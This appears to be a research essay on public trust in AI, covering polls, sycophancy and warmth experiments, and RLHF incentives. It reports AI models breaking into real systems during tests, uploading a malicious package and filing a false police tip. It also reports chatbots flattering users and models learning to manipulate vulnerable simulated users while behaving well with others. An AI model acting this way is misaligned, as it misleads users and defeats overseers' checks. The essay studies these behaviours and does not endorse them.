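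Eder and colleagues ran an experiment on five topics, including taxing the rich. They pooled all five in a regression to estimate, out of 5, how much people who lean moderately to either side would trust different chatbots.

| The chatbot | Trust from a user in favour | Trust from a user against |
|---|---|---|
| Always argues in favour | 3.66 | 3.08 |
| Always argues against | 3.18 | 3.67 |
| Takes each user's side | 3.66 | 3.67 |

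A chatbot does as well as possible with both users by taking each one's side, which means telling them opposite things. It may also give them conflicting answers to factual questions, such as how much money the tax would raise, and at least one answer would be wrong. Eder and colleagues warn that personalising opinions in this way could expose different groups to different versions of reality.

Whether such a chatbot fails its users depends on what they want from it. A campaigner who needs a speech in favour of the tax has good reason to want a chatbot that argues for it. An undecided voter, or a business owner who wants to know what the tax would cost, needs accurate figures even if they are unwelcome. Agreeing with users on a political question can therefore be part of serving them, but it can't replace honest information.

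The experiment included no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell from it how much people would trust a balanced answer. Value similarity theory gives some reason for hope, because it requires people to share only the salient values. People who disagree about tax might both want correct figures and a fair account of the arguments, and a chatbot could show that it shares those aims. But this would work only if they cared more about a fair discussion than about winning it.

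### Treatment and care

In medicine, patients and their advisers usually share the goal of getting the patient well, but they may disagree about how to reach it. For example, a patient with a cold might ask a chatbot to help persuade a doctor to prescribe antibiotics, and the chatbot might explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses. If medical advice works like the debates in Eder and colleagues' experiment, the patient will then trust the chatbot less and think it less competent, even though it is right. Patients may accept correction more readily on medical facts than on politics, but the experiment didn't test that.

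Other medical questions depend on the patient's own values. Someone with advanced cancer may prefer three months at home to six in hospital. An assistant that pushed for the longest possible survival would fail this patient, even if its predictions were accurate. To serve patients well, it has to correct mistaken beliefs but respect unusual priorities, and a patient who refuses treatment may have both.

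It may also be unclear whose priorities count. One of the systems in Hegemann and colleagues' study was a care robot that enforced health goals set by its purchaser against the will of the person it looked after. If a woman bought such a robot to keep her diabetic father away from sweets, she might give it a high score for perceived alignment, while he would say that it led him away from what he wanted. Both could be right, because the robot serves her wishes and probably his health, but not his wish to decide for himself. An average of their scores would not represent either person's view.

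Myers and Everett summarise an experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Political leaders gained trust if they wanted to send scarce medicine wherever it would do the most good, rather than giving it to their own citizens first. In private life, though, people who help strangers instead of their own family tend to seem less trustworthy. Impartiality might therefore make people trust a health ministry's AI system more but a family's personal assistant less. A general-purpose chatbot has to advise both officials and parents, so no fixed degree of impartiality is likely to satisfy all its users.

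## Trust in the companies and governments behind AI

The companies that train and deploy an AI system decide its priorities, within the limits governments set. Users who can't inspect a chatbot's aims can still form an opinion of these companies and governments, and in the Melbourne survey, confidence in institutions was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. In 2026, opinion of them was low in the US and Britain, although YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of Britons used AI every week.

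### The tool and its maker

The polling company Morning Consult regularly asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the results as net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In the US in spring 2026, ChatGPT had a net trust of 18 points, but OpenAI, which makes it, had only about 9. Opinion of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was lower still, though the poll about him measured liking rather than trust. In that poll of 1,801 people for the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), 26% had a favourable opinion of Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 44% had no opinion.

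People can trust a tool more than its maker without contradicting themselves. Users judge ChatGPT largely by the answers it has given them, and OpenAI by what they read in the news. Similarly, someone might distrust Volkswagen after the emissions scandal but still trust their own Volkswagen to get them to work. Unlike a carmaker, however, a chatbot's developer can change the product overnight, so distrust of the developer is also a reason for caution about the chatbot.

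Trust in a company can also extend to its new tools. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted brand that Morning Consult tracks, and Laughlin thinks this helped Gemini, Google's chatbot, catch up with ChatGPT there.

People think much worse of the industry as a whole. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults nationwide how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) drew on surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in August and also found that distrust extended to the executives promoting the technology.

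*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI companies. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. In the United States, an average of 25.5% of people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 32.2% for tobacco brands, but AI is still the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories.

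Most AI brands have positive net trust, yet three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the industry's leaders. This is partly because many people have no opinion of a particular brand, which keeps both trust and distrust low. People may also think better of the product they use than of the industry behind it, much as voters often like their own representative but dislike the legislature.

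### Unable or unwilling

People who distrust an AI company may think that it can't control its models, or that it doesn't care enough to try. Better engineering would address only the first doubt. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, from the consumer organisation Which?, reports both kinds of concern among British consumers. Some worried about AI making mistakes, and others about bad companies misusing it. Quinnipiac's question about leaders doesn't separate these doubts, but some other polls come closer to doing so.

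In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked American adults what uses of AI they thought AI companies were trying to encourage. An earlier online poll of 2,257 likely voters, *National AI Toplines* (2025) from the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether they trusted the companies to "adequately prioritize safety". In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults which statements from a list about AI companies they agreed with.

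| Poll | Question or statement | Answer | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | The companies are innovative and their technology is impressive | 24% agree | Competence |
| Morning Consult | Their products keep getting better | 21% agree | Competence |
| Morning Consult | They sincerely want to limit the harm their products may do | 13% agree | Motives |
| Morning Consult | They put profit before the public good | 31% agree | Motives |
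| Demand Progress | They adequately prioritise safety | 12% trust them to, 70% don't | Motives |
| CBS News | They are trying to give themselves more power | 78% yes | Motives |
| CBS News | They are trying to make scientific and medical advances | 71% yes | Motives |

In Morning Consult's survey, almost twice as many people agreed that AI companies had impressive technology as agreed that they sincerely wanted to limit harm. But few people agreed with praise of any kind, and many seem to have had no firm view. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that the people running them were not trustworthy, so at least 60% chose neither.

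The CBS answers suggest people think the companies have mixed motives. At least 49% must have said both that the companies want more power and that they want scientific and medical advances, since the two shares add up to 149%. Someone with that view might trust a company's medical research but not its lobbying.

Americans' opinion of AI's ability and their trust in businesses to use it responsibly both improved a little between 2023 and 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey conducted with Bentley University. Over those three years, fewer people thought that AI was worse than humans at driving, financial advice and medical advice. Trust in businesses did fall in the last year, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. This doesn't show that alignment trust fell as competence trust rose, because the comparison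 of tasks covers all three years.

### Wanting rules from governments they distrust

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to create assignments, complaining that the government lets AI companies do whatever they want. She doesn't expect the opposition to do better, because she thinks people in Washington are "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves", a complaint about their motives rather than their competence.

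Many Americans share her doubts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on the poll behind the story, in which the research centre AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job of handling AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Still, about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

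Other polls show the same combination of strong demand for rules and weak trust in government. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 89% backed an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. Yet when Morning Consult asked Americans who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of −14 and the federal government −28. In the UK, the consultancy EY (2026) found that 43% of people trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively and 41% trusted governments to do so.

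These answers are less contradictory than they look, because people can want AI regulated without trusting the politicians in charge. Both polls asked about *independent* standards or regulators, which may appeal to people because they distrust politicians. Governments also use AI themselves. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a survey in which more American voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI it asked about. A voter might well want the state to restrict private firms' use of face recognition and also oppose its use by the police.

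Much of this opinion is about institutions people hardly know. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found in a survey of 2,010 Australian adults that only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The work of either can therefore have had little effect on Australians' confidence in AI regulation.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had recklessly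 pursued their tasks despite evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites. In July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

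The incidents gave the public reasons for both kinds of distrust. Connecting a test to the internet by mistake is a failure of competence. A model that carries on anyway has a problem with its aims, and a company that takes two months to tell the police raises questions about the company's aims too.

No published poll isolates the effect of these events on trust in AI companies. The closest before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives in March and September. The March poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults. Quinnipiac had also asked the question in April 2025.

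| AI will do | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |

Opinion worsened sharply in the year before the incidents and then held steady. This is some evidence against a collapse, but not against a smaller effect. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the September poll was about as precise, only a change of nearly five points or more could be distinguished from chance. The question is also about AI's effects on daily life, so a person could lose trust in Anthropic without expecting any more harm from using a chatbot for recipes.

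The timing of the other polls doesn't help much either:

- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of an American survey, but the second ended on 19 July, before the first disclosure. It would make a good baseline for a third.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Nearly all of that period came before the incidents.
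- YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, after a week of public warnings about AI risk. A rise in worry could have come from the warnings.
- The AP-NORC fieldwork and the publication of Quinnipiac's September poll both came before 9 October, so neither could register any reaction to the Philadelphia tip.

Other news also shaped opinion. Ortutay and Sanders mention that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, that Trump opposed one, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Even after a summer of stories about AI agents escaping from tests, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

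Many Americans may also have had no opinion of Anthropic to revise. In spring 2026, 73% had no view on whether to trust the company and 17% trusted it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of 1,690 American adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. If a quarter of the people who trusted Anthropic had stopped over the summer, the share of Americans who trusted it would have fallen by only about four points.

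A survey experiment could measure the effect properly. Researchers would describe the incidents to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone the same questions. One could cover competence, like the question in YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have* (2026) about companies' ability to control their models and prevent their use for hacking. Another should cover whether the companies would put safety before profit.

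### Admitting one's own failures

Anthropic published these failures itself, and whether that helps or harms a company depends on whether the news would have come out anyway. Researchers in crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else can. In *Stealing thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen report an experiment in which people found an organisation more credible if it disclosed a crisis itself than if someone else disclosed it first. Schilke and Reimann likewise found that admitting the use of AI damaged trust less than being exposed, although keeping quiet did the least damage if nobody found out.

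Anthropic's models had left traces on other people's systems, and any of those people might have gone public. Not disclosing was therefore probably a worse option for Anthropic than for a company whose failures stay on its own computers. The Philadelphia case also shows that a company can disclose a failure itself and still anger the people affected by waiting too long.

The kind of failure also affects how trust can be repaired. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues had participants watch a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of knowingly breaking them. A likely reason is that people forgive a competent person one mistake, but treat a single dishonest act as a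 sign of bad character.

By this reasoning, an AI company should gain more by admitting that a test was misconfigured than by admitting that its model was misaligned. The public may not distinguish between the two as engineers do. Someone who already believes that AI companies neglect safety may take "our model acted recklessly" as an admission about the company itself. Someone with no opinion may instead be impressed that the company looked for the problem and published what it found. Companies have room to improve, since only 13% of Americans in Morning Consult's May survey agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products.

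The experiments tested reactions to a single event, whereas Anthropic made a series of disclosures over about ten weeks. Each new disclosure might make the company seem more honest but less competent. Disclosures can also mislead people who compare companies. If one company searches its records thoroughly and reports ten incidents, while a rival barely looks and reports one, newspaper readers could easily conclude that the rival is safer and trust it more.

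### The same chatbot in 28 countries

Comparing countries is another way to separate opinion of AI systems from opinion of the institutions around them. Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. In spring 2026, ChatGPT's net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 22 in Germany, 18 in the US, 11 in the UK and 3 in Canada.

Average net trust in ChatGPT was about 30 points lower in the US, UK, Canada and Australia than in the other countries. Better systems can't explain the higher trust elsewhere, because people in all these countries were rating much the same product. If its quality did differ, ChatGPT would probably work best in English, because so much of its training text is in English.

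The strength of a country's institutions doesn't explain its trust in AI well either. Swedes and the Dutch generally trust their governments more than most people do, but ChatGPT's net trust was only about 10 in both countries. Nigerians gave ChatGPT the highest score, but they have long told pollsters they have little trust in their government. Institutions also change slowly, whereas net trust in Gemini rose by 31 points in Vietnam and 26 in South Korea in one year.

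People's confidence in those who control AI may still matter, even if it has little to do with how well institutions work. Comparing Republicans and Democrats in the US helps test this, because they live under the same federal government and can use the same chatbots. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands stayed near 18 among Republicans from mid-2025 to April 2026. Among Democrats, it fell from over 12 in October 2025 to 7.4. Laughlin notes that the overall US decline coincided with news of AI-related layoffs, mental-health incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. Supporters of both parties could read that news, so the growing gap suggests that politics affects how people interpret it.

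Trust probably also depends on how much people expect to benefit from AI. Americans earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. But across countries, trust is higher in many poorer ones. Both patterns could arise if people trust AI where they expect it to bring opportunities and distrust it where they expect it to take their jobs, but the polls don't test this directly. Some of the differences between countries may also arise because people in some countries tend to answer surveys more positively.

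The same chatbot can deserve more trust from someone who would do worse without it, such as a person who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. So even if ChatGPT is the same everywhere, Nigerians' higher trust in it doesn't necessarily mean that they trust it too much or that Canadians trust it too little.

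## Trust gained without alignment

If changing how a chatbot talks makes users trust it more while it serves them worse, then trust without alignment is possible in practice as well as in principle. To show this, an experiment has to measure both how much people trust a system and how well it treats them. Several recent experiments come close, most of them on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant.

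### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers gave 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, 11,587 messages in which people described something they had done or might do. They then set aside the vague replies and counted how many of the rest approved of the action.

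The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On ordinary requests for advice, humans approved in 39% of cases. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart plots each model's difference from the human rate. That would put the models close to 90%. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

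Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested how such replies affect readers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. Each person read either a reply from GPT-4o that took their side or a rewritten version that followed the forum's verdict against them. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

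The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were when the reply took the participant's side, on scales that run up to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
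| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Performance trust, which covers whether a system seems capable and dependable, is close to competence trust. Moral trust, which covers truthfulness, integrity and goodwill, is close to alignment trust. In the live chat, performance trust was 8% higher and moral trust 9% higher for the model that took the user's side. Participants rated this model as more honest, even though it was instructed to approve of them whatever they had done. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

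Few participants seem to have noticed that the model was flattering them. The verdict was fixed before they typed anything, whether the model flattered or condemned them. Yet the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or free from bias, and used such words about equally often for the condemning model.

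Even a perfectly rational user could make this mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes mathematically what happens when an AI system selects examples that fit the user's hypothesis and the user treats them as a fair sample. Suppose someone who believes in a diet asks a chatbot for evidence and receives ten stories of people who lost weight on it. The chatbot could have found ten such stories for almost any diet, so they are weak evidence for this one, but a user who takes them as a fair sample becomes very sure that it works.

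The live chat has two weaknesses as evidence that the flattering model served people badly. Nobody knows who was in the right in the participants' own quarrels, so some may have deserved the approval. The alternative was also a poor example of good advice, because it told everyone that they had behaved unacceptably. Part of the gap in trust may exist because people disliked being condemned by a machine. The imagined quarrels avoid the first problem, since the forum had already judged them, but not the second.

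### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

Two later studies used fairer comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and a third that challenged the user's views. All three had the same instructions about tone, so the comparison isolates the effect of agreement better than the live chat did.

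In the main experiment, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with one of the chatbots every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice. That intention is close to trust in the sense of a willingness to be vulnerable. Feeling understood also increased over the three weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations.

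By the end, these participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

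The neutral comparison also weakens part of the case against sycophancy. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have arisen because the condemning model pushed people towards apologising. But Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral condition and found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. If so, a neutral chatbot has some of the same effect as a sycophantic one, and comparing the two understates the harm of sycophancy.

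Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be extremely sycophantic, and left a fourth version as it was. All four did about equally well on neutral questions. Under repeated pressure from a user who insisted on a wrong answer, their accuracy diverged:

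| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed three political proposals, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the versions. They trusted the ordinary version more than the accurate one (4.26 against 3.73 out of 5) and found it more satisfying, so a company that made its chatbot more accurate under pressure would have lost trust. They did not trust the sycophantic versions any more than the ordinary one. There may therefore be a limit to how much trust sycophancy can gain, and the ordinary model may already have reached it.

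Because this study measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, it doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. In a writing exercise with another 198 people, which version people used made no detectable difference to the quality of the finished emails, so a flattering assistant may do little harm in routine work.

### A friendlier manner

Developers can also gain trust by giving a system human features. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a similar self-driving car that also had a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the car with the human features most. It drove only as well as the nameless self-driving car, so the features had raised trust without making the car more trustworthy, though people lost nothing by trusting it.

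Cheng and colleagues varied both whether replies took the user's side and whether they were written in a neutral style or the warm, informal style of a close friend. The style made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, but it did affect moral trust. In the neutral style, taking the user's side raised moral trust by 0.61 points. The estimated interaction between style and agreement was −0.57, which implies that taking the user's side barely raised moral trust in the warm style. Perhaps warmth and agreement both suggest goodwill, so a reply with one gains little from the other. However, the interaction estimate is very imprecise, and the true value could be close to zero.

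Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. This is a problem for developers who hope that a kinder tone might make an honest chatbot as trusted as a flattering one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

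The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions, where the increase was largest. The published headline figure of 10 to 30 points must therefore describe particular models and conditions. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, so even the average increase is substantial.

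The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote. It widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, but narrowed to 5.2 points when the user deferred to the model. Warm models were therefore least reliable with the users who most needed careful answers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will confirm that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

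Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. Models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have concluded that the warm style was harmless.

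The experiment measured how warm the models seemed, but not whether users trusted them more, so the case that warmth raises trust as accuracy falls combines evidence from different studies. The loss of accuracy is also not inevitable, since instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to soften the truth, as people often do to be kind. Examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might teach them to be warm and still tell the truth.

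### How training can reward seeming right

A chatbot can become a flatterer without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score any answer.
3. The developer trains the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

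The developer wants a correct or helpful answer. People approve of an answer that looks correct or helpful in the few minutes they have to judge it, and the reward model only imitates their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that training can exploit the gaps between the developer's goal, people's approval and the reward model's scores. If people tend to approve of confident or flattering answers, the reward model will learn to favour them, and the chatbot can then raise its score by becoming more confident or flattering instead of more accurate.

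*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's mistakes. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with a mistake becomes more common if e^(βr) is higher on average for answers that agree with it than for answers that correct it.

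A simple case shows how much a small bias can matter. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, and people comparing its answers prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. Suppose all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. The standard method of turning choices into scores then sets the difference between the two at the logarithm of 1.5 (60/40). Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β.

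| Strength of training (β) | Agreement with the mistake if 60% prefer agreement | Agreement with the mistake if 60% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training can thus make the chatbot almost certain to agree with the mistake, even if the people who judge its answers only mildly prefer agreement. But the same training almost eliminates that agreement if those people lean slightly the other way. It also has little to amplify if the chatbot hardly ever agreed with the mistake before.

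Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On these, choosing the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets made agreement more common, while on the rest it made correction more common. Human approval therefore favoured the truth on most questions, but a model that had been through RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

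Wen and colleagues were the first to show with real people that standard RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, they approved the story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. With one reward model, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong story answers, up from 41%. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

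This evidence is now much weaker than it seemed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. The reward model did not see the stories at all. The chatbot could therefore rarely find the correct answer, and the reward model could not check answers against the stories, so training could mainly improve persuasiveness.

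When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Part of the programming result may still hold, because the cuts affected only about a third of those problems. Still, Wen and colleagues' experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It suggests a narrower worry about tasks where neither the model nor its judge can easily establish the truth. Those tasks are likely to become more common as people give AI systems work that is harder to check.

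Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that it has done so in real products trained on user feedback, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Users are riskier judges than paid evaluators because they rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, since someone who has made a mistake is likely to prefer the answer that repeats it, but they have not tested the idea.

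In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and its average trust ratings would look excellent.

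*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that users often clicked the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model that predicted these clicks gave flattering answers higher scores. The team therefore decided not to train its chatbots directly on these predictions. It still used them as one of several scores when ranking possible answers, so the pressure towards flattery was reduced but not removed.

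### Claims that nobody has checked

A company can also change what people believe about a system without changing the system. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some people that a chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative ones, and a third group that it had none. Everyone then talked to the same chatbot. People who believed it cared about them found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. An unsupported statement about motives can therefore affect how people judge ability, as shared opinions did in Eder and colleagues' experiment.

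In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined quarrels, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had. This false statement raised moral trust by 1.09 points, compared with 0.68 points for flattering participants by taking their side. It also raised performance trust by 0.56 points.

But the stated source did not change how much the replies influenced people. Those who knew they were reading AI advice trusted it less, yet a flattering reply made them just as sure they were right. Labels can evidently lower the trust people report without changing how far they follow the advice, which weakens the case that labelling AI content will protect people from it. A company could comply with a labelling rule, accept slightly lower trust scores and keep nearly all of its influence.

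Companies' ethics statements and safety reports are harder to study in this way, because their effect depends on what readers assume about them. Readers can assume too much, as many have with privacy policies. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. A policy may simply list the ways the company shares that information. People who hear that an AI company has a safety framework could make a similar mistake by assuming it rules out whatever worries them.

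Labels from outside organisations can also mislead if the organisation doesn't check properly. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, then the best-known seal of approval for websites' handling of personal data. He found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and its seal was most useful to sites that had reason to expect suspicion from visitors. BBBOnline, a competitor, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with its seal appeared to be more trustworthy. A "safe AI" label that is easy to get might also attract the wrong companies, although websites in the 2000s were much easier to test than AI systems are now.

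### Modest effects and honest uses

In most of these experiments, the gain in trust was modest. When a chatbot took the user's side for eight rounds of live chat, trust rose by less than half a point on a scale that runs to 7. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues compared how inclined people were to ask the chatbot with how inclined they were to ask friends or family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic chatbot would have the smaller gap only about 55 times in 100. A difference this small may still be valuable to companies with millions of users.

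Nearly all of the evidence on trust comes from questionnaires, and most of it from a single session. People who rate a chatbot as more trustworthy won't necessarily share their bank details with it. A little of the evidence is about what people chose or did, such as the finding that 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also analysed the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. That difference is larger than one would expect from the trust ratings, but it reflects the influence of the advice, which can be separate from trust, as the experiment with labels showed.

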